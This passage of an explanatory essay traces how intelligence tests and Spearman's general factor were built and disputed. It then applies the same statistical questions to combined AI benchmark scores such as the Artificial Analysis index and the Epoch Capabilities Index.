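With a divisor of sixteen, Buck's result gives an IQ of 56, too far below Terman's line of 70 for ordinary chance error to explain. But even a repeatable score would not have shown that her difficulties were inherited, because, as Binet had warned, a score does not show its own cause. It also would not have shown that she could not raise a child. The other evidence was worse. The historian Paul Lombardo later found that Buck had moved up normally at school until her foster family took her out, and that she had become pregnant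 after a relative of theirs raped her. Her lawyer had close ties to the institution and barely contested the state's case. The baby, Vivian, later made her school's honour roll before dying of an illness at eight.

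## What a common factor in human test scores does and does not show

Brigham withdrew his ranking of nations after deciding that the parts of Army Alpha did not measure one thing. The belief that they did drew on serious research by the English psychologist Charles Spearman. In 1904 he reported that children who did well on one kind of mental task tended to do well on others, and he argued that a single general ability explained this pattern. If he was right, the total score on a mixed set of items was a reasonable measure of that ability. Two children who passed different items on Terman's scale but got the same total would then have roughly the same general ability.

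### Spearman's evidence

Spearman's main evidence came from the 24 oldest children at a village school in Berkshire and 33 boys at a preparatory school that mostly trained pupils for Harrow. The children had to say which of two tones was higher. In the village they also judged which of two weights was heavier and which of two shades was darker. Spearman compared the results with examination marks at the preparatory school and, in the village, with the opinions of the teacher and two older pupils about who was bright. He found these correlations at the preparatory school:

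| | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, a pattern psychologists now call the positive manifold. Spearman was more struck by the order of the correlations. Classics correlates most strongly with everything else, French usually comes next, and the correlations get smaller towards the right and the bottom of the table.

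He explained this order with one general factor, later written g. Suppose each test has a "loading", which is its correlation with the factor, and that the tests have nothing else in common. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate at 0.72. For any four tests, it follows that

r12 × r34 = r13 × r24

where r12 is the correlation between tests 1 and 2, and so on. Both sides are the product of the same four loadings. Spearman later used this equation as his standard sign of a single factor. For his four school subjects, 0.83 × 0.64 is 0.53 and 0.78 × 0.67 is 0.52, while the third way of pairing them, 0.70 × 0.67, gives 0.47. With so few boys, that is reasonably close.

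Some of Spearman's conclusions went further than his data could support. Chance errors in measurement make correlations look weaker than they are, and he devised a formula to correct for this. In the village, the sense tests correlated with the ratings of intelligence at 0.38 on average. The two kinds of rating correlated with each other at 0.55, and the sense tests with one another at 0.25. The corrected figure is 0.38 ÷ √(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1, so he concluded that the factor common to the sense tests was the same as the factor common to the ratings. But with 24 children, the 0.25 could easily have been 0.40, which would have made the corrected figure 0.81.

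Spearman also found an exception in his results. Two Latin exercises had something in common that the French exercises lacked, and the French exercises also had something in common with each other. He therefore limited his theory to reasonably different activities, and wrote that these shared a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets allowed for a quite different explanation, that the activities shared several functions rather than one.

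The theory implied that test builders could measure g well by combining tests that were each a mediocre guide to it. If four such tests, each with a loading of 0.71, share nothing except g, their total correlates with g at 0.89. The total of sixteen correlates at 0.97, because whatever is peculiar to each test largely cancels out. With enough tests, it hardly matters which ones the examiner picks, a principle Spearman called the "indifference of the indicator".

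### What a share of the variance means

Psychologists often report how much of the variance in a set of tests a single component accounts for. Take four tests that all correlate with one another at 0.5, and rescale each so that its variance is 1. The total variance is then 4. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person, on the condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. These four tests are interchangeable, so each gets a weight of ½. The variance of that sum, called its eigenvalue, is

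1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5

If four standardized tests all correlate at 0.5 with one another, their first principal component has a variance of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. The 1 is a test's own variance, and the 3 × 0.5 comes from its correlations with the other three. The four tests have a total variance of 4, so the component accounts for 62.5% of it.

If a school replaced four test scores with one number, the best number would preserve 62.5% of the variance. The remaining 37.5% consists of differences between a child's own scores, such as doing well on one test and poorly on another.

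The first principal component's share of the variance in test scores is less impressive than it sounds, because it is above zero even when the tests are uncorrelated. With four tests, the share is 25% if they are uncorrelated and 40% if every correlation is 0.2. It also depends on the number of tests. If every correlation is 0.5, the share is 75% with two tests and 55% with ten.

None of these figures shows why the tests correlate, because they are calculated from the correlations alone. Whenever the correlations are all positive, every test has a positive loading on the first component. *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) describes generating random positive correlations among five imaginary tests a thousand times. On average, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance, although no underlying cause had produced the correlations. The paper also reports an analysis of ten features of different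 car models, including price, weight and engine size, in which the first factor roughly meant "bigger". That factor is a useful description of cars, but it is not a separate thing inside a car that makes its engine large and its wheelbase long.

Random positive correlations usually violate Spearman's equation, so a set of tests that satisfied it looked like real evidence for one underlying ability.

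### Thomson's dice

In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that even this pattern did not require a general factor. He used dice to represent the elements of ability, and each of ten imaginary tests was the sum of certain dice. Thirty-six dice counted towards two to five tests each, and another 109 counted towards one test each. Thomson and his students threw all 145 dice once for each boy in an imaginary class of 36. They then applied Spearman's own criterion to the totals and got 1.04, when a value of about 1 was supposed to prove a general factor. Thomson calculated that an investigator would need more than a thousand pupils even to begin to tell his dice from a real general factor.

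Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the dice in advance. Thomson agreed that the arrangement was not random, but replied that someone who saw only the scores could not rule out such an arrangement.

In later versions he left the arrangement to chance. Suppose the mind has N independent elements, all equally variable, and a test score is the sum of the elements that the test uses. Test i draws a random share pi of them, and test j draws a share pj. On average they have pi × pj × N elements in common, so their expected correlation is

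r = (pi × pj × N) ÷ √(pi × N × pj × N) = √(pi × pj)

If four tests use shares of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the correlations are:

| One pair of tests | The other pair | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: √0.20 = 0.447 | 3 and 4: √0.06 = 0.245 | 0.11 |
| 1 and 3: √0.15 = 0.387 | 2 and 4: √0.08 = 0.283 | 0.11 |
| 1 and 4: √0.10 = 0.316 | 2 and 3: √0.12 = 0.346 | 0.11 |

The three products are exactly equal before rounding, as Spearman's equation requires. Yet out of 1,000 elements, only about 12 would enter into all four tests (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012). A single factor with loadings of √0.5, √0.4, √0.3 and √0.2 would produce the same six correlations, so we cannot tell from the correlations alone which model is true. Thomson thought the mathematics left the question open, and he warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction.

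Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson had merely renamed the general ability he wanted to remove. The shares play the same role as loadings, and any element can contribute to any test, so the whole pool is a general ability divided into small pieces. This seems a fair criticism of the random version, and of Thomson's later claim that chance alone explains the pattern. It has less force against the 1916 dice, none of which counted towards more than half of the tests. In Spearman's model, two people with the same g also have the same amount of one thing, whereas in Thomson's they may have the same total from largely different elements.

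Thomson's model also fits some findings poorly. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two psychologists who defended g, pointed out that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although under the model a narrow test should draw on few elements. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem to share most of their elements, but scores on the two tasks correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, but if abilities drew on overlapping elements, the damage should affect many of them.

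### Several abilities, with or without one above them

The strict form of Spearman's theory also failed. In larger and more varied sets of tests, similar tests correlated more strongly than a single factor could explain, as his Latin and French exercises had done. In the 1930s Thurstone instead proposed about seven factors, or "primary mental abilities", including verbal comprehension, facility with numbers and spatial visualisation. He wanted schools to look at a pupil's score on each ability instead of a single total.

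If Thurstone's primary abilities were fully independent, tests of different abilities would hardly correlate. Psychologists found the clusters he predicted, but they also found positive correlations between the clusters, and Thurstone eventually accepted that there might be a general factor above his primary ones.

The American psychologist John Carroll reanalysed several hundred sets of test data and in 1993 published a hierarchy that includes both a general factor, g, and broad abilities such as memory or reasoning. Specific tasks, such as repeating digits, are at the bottom, the broad abilities are in the middle, and g is at the top. Suppose every task has a loading of 0.7 on its broad ability, and every broad ability has a loading of 0.8 on g. Two memory tasks then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A memory task and a reasoning task correlate at 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.31, and Spearman's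 single factor cannot account for the difference.

The hierarchy also implies that specific abilities can improve a forecast based on g. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports wide agreement on the hierarchy, and that specific abilities do refine long-term forecasts of important social outcomes. However, Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, object to calling the standard model that grew out of Carroll's work a theory of intelligence. The model describes how the correlations are arranged but does not explain what in the mind produces them.

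### Abilities that help each other grow

In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed one such explanation, mutualism, in which abilities correlate because they help one another develop. For instance, a child with a better short-term memory learns better strategies, which then let the child use memory more efficiently.

They adapted equations that biologists use for species in an ecosystem. Each mental process grows towards a limit of its own, but help from other processes can carry it further. When growth stops, the level of process i is

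xi = Ki + the sum of (Mij × xj) over all the other processes

where Ki is its own limit and Mij is how strongly process j helps process i. In their main simulation, 1,000 imaginary people each had 16 processes, with limits averaging 3 and every M set at 0.05. For a person with average limits, each process reaches 3 ÷ (1 − 15 × 0.05), which is 12, or four times what it would have reached alone.

The 16 limits were independent of each other, but the final abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. Van der Maas and colleagues then ran a second simulation in which the abilities did not help each other but their limits were correlated, as they would be if one general resource affected them all. It produced almost the same correlations. Because the first simulation contained no general ability, a good fit to one factor cannot prove that general ability exists.

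In the general resource simulation, the correlations only grew stronger with age, whereas in the mutualism simulation they grew stronger and then weaker. With slightly more mutual help, they rose early and stayed level. Studies of real children disagree about whether g weakens with age, so this difference has not settled which model is right. Mutualism also predicts that nobody will find one gene or brain property that corresponds to g, and van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, conclude that the search for one is useless if the model is accurate.

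The simulations show that abilities strengthening one another could produce the positive manifold, but they did not measure how much this happens among real abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues also had to assume weak correlations between the genetic influences on different processes to reproduce the finding that tests with higher g loadings tend to be more heritable. That assumption brings back a little of the common cause they wanted to do without.

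### Overlapping processes and bottlenecks

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. They developed Thomson's idea, but specified the kinds of elements involved and did not leave the overlap to chance. According to Conway and colleagues, each item requires several processes. Some processes control attention, for example by keeping a goal in mind or resisting distraction, and many kinds of test require them. Others are specific to words, numbers or space. No single process is necessary for every item. The attention processes make all tests correlate, and the specific ones make similar tests correlate more strongly with each other.

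The theory also assumes that strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another. Suppose a child has a 90% chance of meeting a puzzle's demands on attention and a 50% chance of meeting its spatial demands. The chance of solving it is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, and even perfect attention would raise that only to 50%. If the chance of meeting the attention demands is 30%, the child cannot do better than 30%, even with perfect spatial ability. Weak attention therefore limits scores on the many kinds of test that require it.

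This implies that correlations between tests should be higher among low scorers. Some studies have found this, but van der Maas and colleagues note that others have not. Conway and colleagues admit that the theory originally treated the attention processes as a "black box", and that psychologists still disagree about what these processes are and how to measure them.

More correlations from a single day of testing are unlikely to decide between these accounts, but a training experiment might help. Suppose a course improves young children's short-term memory for words and has no other direct effect. The accounts suggest different results on other tests:

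| Account | Expected effect on other tests |
|---|---|
| One general ability causes the correlations | None, unless the course also raises that ability, in which case all scores rise in line with their loadings |
| Thurstone's separate abilities | Gains only on tests that use memory |
| Thomson's elements | Immediate gains on any test that uses the trained elements |
| Mutualism | Little at first, then gradual gains in abilities that memory helps to develop |
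| Process overlap | Little beyond verbal tests, whereas training that improved control of attention would help much more widely |

Carroll's hierarchy is not in the table because it could describe the correlations under several of these accounts.

### The case for g

Psychologists who disagree about what explains the positive manifold all accept that it exists. They have found it with very different tests and in many populations. Conway and colleagues, who do not believe in a general ability, say the common factor usually explains 40–60% of the variance, though *g, a Statistical Myth* gives a typical figure of about a third. Conway and colleagues also accept that g predicts school achievement, job performance, income, health and longevity.

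Perhaps the most impressive evidence comes from people who have taken several independently designed sets of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which looks for a similar factor in the benchmark scores of AI systems, cites a 2004 study by Wendy Johnson and colleagues in which the g factors from different sets correlated above 0.95. This makes it hard to dismiss g as an accident of one designer's choice of tasks. Some of the agreement may arise because test designers tend to keep tasks that correlate with existing tests, which is part of the circularity that Akbay complains about. But this selection does not explain why g also predicts how long people live.

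Still, Thomson's random model would produce the same agreement. If each test draws on a random half of the elements, the totals for two sets of ten tests correlate at 0.91, and the totals for two sets of twenty correlate at 0.95, even before any correction for what is specific to single tests. The fact that test scores predict success at work and school does not distinguish the models either. Most jobs and school subjects require many abilities, so a sum of many abilities should predict success in them whether or not the abilities have a common cause.

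### Summary or cause

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological g, a real capacity that makes the scores correlate. The evidence for psychometric g is very strong. Psychological g may exist, but psychologists have not agreed on what it would be in the mind or brain. Kovacs and Conway (2019) reject psychological g and interpret IQ as an index of specific abilities.

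According to Tredoux, Thomson similarly compared g to a cost-of-living index in 1950. Such an index is useful enough for governments to base decisions on. It rises when rents rise, but it does not cause the increase. If g is a summary of this kind, a girl's high g does not explain why she does well at both vocabulary and puzzles, because it is calculated from those results.

A summary score is enough to forecast which pupils will cope with next year's lessons. Berkeley's schools assumed more. They took a low score to mean that a child had roughly reached his limit, and they stopped preparing him for the regular class. That makes sense only if the score reflects a lasting capacity that limits all his work. If the score is an average of separate abilities, one child may score low because of a poor vocabulary and another because of poor attention, and each might improve with different teaching.

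Terman's argument that IQ is partly inherited does not decide between the two interpretations. As *g, a Statistical Myth* points out, height and blood fat levels are both heritable, so a score that added them would be heritable too, even though it would not correspond to any single thing in the body.

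## How AI benchmark results are combined into one number, and what that number captures

A total score works fairly well for human tests because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. AI systems show a similar pattern, but it can have different causes. The total also depends on the method used to combine the results, the simplest being averaging.

### Averages and weights

Suppose model A scores 90 on a coding benchmark and 50 on a mathematics benchmark, while model B scores 60 and 75:

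| | Coding | Mathematics | Average with equal weights | Average if mathematics counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 63.3 |
| Model B | 60 | 75 | 67.5 | 70 |

A leads if the two benchmarks count equally, and B leads if mathematics counts double. The order changes once mathematics has more than about 55% of the weight. Neither ranking is a mistake, since a company that wants help with programming has good reason to prefer A, and one that mostly needs calculations may prefer B.

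If A had beaten B on both benchmarks, no choice of weights could have put B first. The weights affect the ranking when models have different strengths, especially when their totals are close.

Published averages involve the same kind of choice. In version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives 30% of the weight to long tasks a model carries out with software tools, 20% to coding, 30% to general tasks and 20% to scientific reasoning. Humanity's Last Exam counts for 10% by itself. On a test of factual knowledge, the share of questions a model gets right also counts for 10%, but its success at not making up answers counts for 5%. A hospital might want to reverse those two weights.

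Replacing the tests can also change the order. The software developer Simon Willison quotes an early result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 61 on the index. That was level with the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis added two evaluations of professional work, dropped GPQA Diamond, and doubled the weight of evaluations with private questions or answers to 40%. It then made a further revision, which replaced one evaluation and made another harder. The ranking changed as follows:

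| Model | Before the revisions | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Above Astra | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |

Astra had overtaken Muse Spark and tied Fable 5.1. Every score with a known earlier value fell, so a model that scores 53 on the new version is not necessarily worse than one that scored 61 on the old version.

Artificial Analysis had good reasons for these changes. The leading models all scored close to the maximum on GPQA Diamond, so it added nearly the same amount to each one's average. Private questions also make it harder for companies to train their models for the test. But someone who compared the two rankings might easily have thought that Astra had improved.

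Astra and Fable 5.1 also reached the same total in different ways, like the two children with the same IQ on Terman's scale. Astra completed 59.1% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model works through a computer's command line, and Fable 5.1 completed 52.0%. Terminal-Bench counts for 10% of the index, so this lead added 0.7 points to Astra's total. Fable 5.1 did better on a set of long office projects and on scientific programming. The index leaves out cost, which averaged $3.26 per task for Astra and $7.63 for Fable 5.1.

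### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An average of benchmark scores is hard to use over several years because old benchmarks become saturated and nobody runs every new benchmark on every old model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index to address this problem. The index combines 41 benchmarks and can place two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

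Epoch AI borrowed the method from item response theory, a family of models that estimate ability and item difficulty together, on one scale. It treats each whole benchmark roughly as item response theory treats a single item. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. This sounds circular, but a computer can search for the values of both that best fit all the scores at once. The formula is

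score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The last symbol, σ, stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(2) is 0.88, and a model that scores 27% is one unit below it, because σ(−1) is 0.27. The models are therefore three units apart. If α were 2, the same scores would imply a gap of only 1.5 units, because the same difference in capability changes the score more on a steeper benchmark.

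An invented example shows how the method compares models that have no benchmark in common. Every slope is again 1. An old model scores 88% on an easy benchmark, which puts it two units above that benchmark. A second model scores 95% on the easy benchmark, which puts it three units above, but only 27% on a hard one. The hard benchmark is therefore one unit above the second model and four above the easy benchmark. A new model is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 73%, which puts it one unit above that benchmark, five above the easy one and three above the old model. The comparison depends entirely on the second model, so an error in either of its scores would shift the result. Epoch AI reduces this risk by requiring at least four benchmark scores for each model.

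The formula implies that the more capable of two models should score higher on every benchmark, so it cannot reproduce the results of models A and B above, where each was better at one subject. Fitting a single capability value to each model treats part of that difference as error. Epoch AI accepts that a highly specialised model may get a low index even if it is very capable in its own field, and it publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering.

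The fitted slopes act much like weights, although nobody sets them by hand. A benchmark has more influence on the index if its scores rise steeply with the capability implied by the other benchmarks, and less if it ranks the models quite differently from them, because its slope will then be shallow. Terman chose items for the Stanford-Binet in much the same way, by checking whether children with high IQs passed them more often. Both methods are good at finding what a set of tests has in common, which may not be what the user needs.

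### Where 130 and 150 come from

The formula uses only the difference between C and D. Epoch AI could add 100 to every capability and every difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes, without changing any predicted score. To set the scale, it assigned 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, which had scored 2.7 on an earlier version. The zero is arbitrary, as it is for temperatures in Celsius, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

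These are some of the values that Epoch AI listed on 1 September 2026:

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
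| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

The intervals for the last three models overlap almost completely, so their order means little, but the gap between any of them and GPT-4 is far larger than the uncertainty.

The values also move when Epoch AI adds data. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. By September both had gained more than a point. Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, so a model's value can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. The ADeLe Team, which works on a rival method, objects that this makes such a scale unstable. A shift of a point or so doesn't affect a comparison with GPT-4, but it could matter to a company that used a fixed cutoff to decide whether to release a model.

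### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of these steps depends on the choice of curve. On the logistic curve with a slope of 1, the rises from 50% to 73%, 73% to 88% and 88% to 95% each count as one unit. On the cumulative normal curve, another common S-shaped curve, if the first rise counts as one unit, the second counts as 0.91 and the third as 0.80. Other curves can fit benchmark scores about as well as the logistic one, so the scores alone do not show which steps are really equal.

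IQ has the same problem. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because psychologists fit the scores to a bell curve.

According to the essay, the choice of curve is a fairly small problem by itself. Index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain rank order, so a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same. The essay's larger concern is the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, which Epoch AI can only shift and stretch. If real progress slowed while each new benchmark separated models over a narrower range of ability, scores could keep rising at the old pace. Epoch AI can use its formula to distinguish this from steady progress only if the assumed shape is right for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the scores establish the order of the models but not the distances between them.

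This matters for claims about the speed of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best score on the index had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. The September 2026 figures show the leading score rising by 14 points a year with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 6 points a year with earlier kinds of model. These figures show that progress more than doubled in speed only if a point near 155 represents as much progress as a point near 130.

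Epoch AI supports its claim with a second measure, the time horizon published by the research group METR, which also began to grow faster in 2024. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete about half the time. The agreement is useful, but both measures could share the same distortion, because test designers choose tasks that separate the models available at the time. The two scales also make the same progress look very different. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon grows about sevenfold each year, so a straight line on the index chart becomes a steep upward curve on the time horizon chart.

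### What the factor studies found

A single index is a reasonable summary only if benchmarks rank models in mostly the same order, and they do. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks ranked the models tested on both, and found a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields, so rankings are almost as similar across fields, such as mathematics and coding, as within one.

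Several studies have applied factor analysis, the method psychologists use to look for g. The largest, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository where many entries are slight variations on one another. To avoid greatly overstating the sample size, Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing names and sizes, which left 591 models. Two larger samples with looser rules gave very similar results.

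The models had taken 12 tests, including school mathematics, reading and subject knowledge. In a question from one test, a woman is trying to wash a dog that keeps running away, and the model must choose what is most likely to happen next. Scores on all the tests correlated positively with each other, and one general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in scores, according to Krakauer. Ilić and Gignac also found a smaller factor that combined knowledge and reading. They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has already learned.

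Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed Artificial Analysis's results for 156 newer models on ten benchmarks. They again found one factor, on which every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal components instead, and found a large first component and a much smaller second one. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), including Andrew Conway, who helped to develop process overlap theory, found three factors in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

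| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor with 66% of the variance, and a smaller one |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | First component with about half of the variance, second borderline |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
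| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component with 90% |

*One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of leading models from August 2026, found that the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. It also used parallel analysis, which compares each component with the largest ones that random data of the same size would produce. Only the first component passed this test, with an eigenvalue of 9.53 against a threshold of 1.79.

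The percentages are not strictly comparable, because factor analysis and principal components treat the variance unique to each test differently, and the tests differ from study to study. Still, the general factor usually accounts for a larger share of the variance in AI scores than in human scores.

Studies may disagree over the number of factors partly because they test different models on different benchmarks. The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis can only find abilities in which the test-takers differ. If every model in a study can write grammatical English, or none can control a robot, that ability will not appear as a factor. A researcher who tests another generation of models may therefore find different factors, even with the same method. Similarly, a study with ten reasoning tests and no vision tests cannot find a separate visual ability.

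Part of the general factor may be model size. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, scored higher on the factor, though with diminishing returns. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that ordinary factor methods mistake a model's scale for one of its capabilities. A method that separated the two fitted the data more simply than ordinary factor analysis and predicted results on new tasks better than a common way of forecasting scores from principal components. Larger models do tend to do better at most things, but size is not itself a skill, which is a reason for caution about the name "general capability".

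### Krakauer's weakening factor

To see whether the general factor has changed over time, Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and calculated the first component for four benchmarks in each. Its share of the variance peaked at 92%, then fell to 64% once companies began releasing reasoning models. He suggests that models may have started to specialise, with some better at searching for solutions and others at recalling a wide range of facts.

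That would be an important change, but the last period contains only four models. Four models can look alike on several benchmarks by chance, which makes the first component large even if the benchmarks have nothing in common. The last column of this table gives a rough calculation of the average share that would result from unrelated, normally distributed scores:

| Period | Models | Share of first component | Share expected from unrelated scores |
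|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | About 70% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | About 45% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | About 50% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% | About 60% |

The general factor is clear in the middle two periods. In the last one, 64% is close to what chance would produce, so it can't show whether the factor weakened, disappeared or stayed as strong as before. Krakauer writes that there are too few models to confirm a second factor. The newer studies do not support a collapse either, since a first factor or component still accounts for 75% to 79% of the variance in the 2026 samples. But these studies combine models from different dates or use other benchmarks, so they do not repeat his comparison.

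### Why models are not like a class of children

When psychologists study g, they usually compare people of similar age, because older children are better than younger ones at almost everything. In a mixed group of six-year-olds and twelve-year-olds, vocabulary would correlate with shoe size. Studies of AI often mix older and newer models in the same way.

Combining model generations in one sample can make unrelated benchmarks appear strongly correlated. Suppose that coding and mathematics scores are uncorrelated among models of the same generation. The older generation averages 30 on both benchmarks and the newer one averages 70, with a standard deviation of 10 within each generation. If a researcher samples equal numbers from both generations, the variance on each benchmark is 500, of which 400 comes from the gap between generations. The correlation between coding and mathematics is then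 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8, entirely because newer models score higher on both. With four such benchmarks, the first component would account for 85% of the variance.

Real benchmarks are probably correlated even within a generation of models, and the models Ilić and Gignac studied were mostly less than a year old. But Epoch AI warns that the correlations it found tend to be higher for benchmarks that include models from many years. METR's time horizon, for example, includes models from 2019 to late 2025, and models released so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Comparing only models from the same few months would avoid this problem but leave very small samples, as in Krakauer's last period.

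Models also have more in common than children in one school do. Most large language models have similar designs and learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Several models in a sample may come from the same company, which often builds a new model from the methods and data of the last one. A sample of 156 models therefore contains much less independent information than a sample of 156 unrelated people.

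Finally, companies know which benchmarks customers will look at. A company that wants to lead on coding, mathematics and office work can collect training data for all three. Its scores on those benchmarks will then rise together even if learning one skill doesn't improve the others, and contamination can add to the effect. Children practise for tests too, but a company can also design its next model to correct the weaknesses it found in the last one's results.

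The rise in the index still reflects real improvement. Claude Fable 5 is better than GPT-4 across a very wide range of tasks. But it is a mistake to treat the correlations as evidence of a single ability, or to expect a small lead on the index to hold on an untested task.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one dimension captures so much of the variation. If the cause is "deep", one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can raise only that ability, and raising it makes the model better at everything. If the cause is "contingent", models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. They rise together because customers want all of them and companies have the money to pursue them all at once. These two explanations resemble Spearman's general ability and Thomson's many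 elements, except that in the contingent case developers, not chance, produce the correlations.

Both explanations predict a large first component, so another study that finds one will not show which is right. Epoch AI also examined the much smaller second component. It was high for benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and low for some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's analyst could not identify the pattern until a colleague recognized it as Claude's. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

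Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If one ability determined all the scores, that focus should have improved their mathematics too. Epoch AI treats this as a little evidence for the contingent explanation, which seems right. However, the second component was only borderline when compared with random data. Epoch AI also had to fill gaps in the scores with estimates from similar models, which may have made the results look tidier than they were.

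Companies also spend heavily on training material for particular industries. This spending would make sense whether each skill needs its own training or practice in one industry helps with many others. Earlier AI systems provide evidence for both possibilities. DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models beat specialised programs at many language tasks after learning to predict ordinary web text.

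A better test would use an unusual benchmark that no company had prepared for. If models that lead on the index also led on that benchmark, this would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make unusual tests look less related to general capability than they are.

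Haznitrama and colleagues came close to such a test. They gave ten models puzzles based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human test that involves working out the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on the image version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With at most ten models, though, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. When the researchers combined the puzzles with two other tests adapted from human psychology, the correlation with the standard average was 0.86. These results don't clearly favour either explanation.

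*AGC-Bench* (2026) measured creativity in 83 models. One factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance across six kinds of creative work, and that factor remained after adjusting for the models' reasoning ability. This is some evidence against a single ability that covers both creativity and reasoning, although a general ability could include more than the reasoning tests measured.

An experiment inside a company could be more decisive. Developers could train one copy of a model on coding and another on an equal amount of varied material, then test both on subjects that neither copy's training material covered. Large gains in, say, chemistry and translation from coding alone would support the deep explanation, while gains limited to coding would support the contingent one. The result could well fall between the two, with coding helping mathematics a good deal and translation hardly at all.

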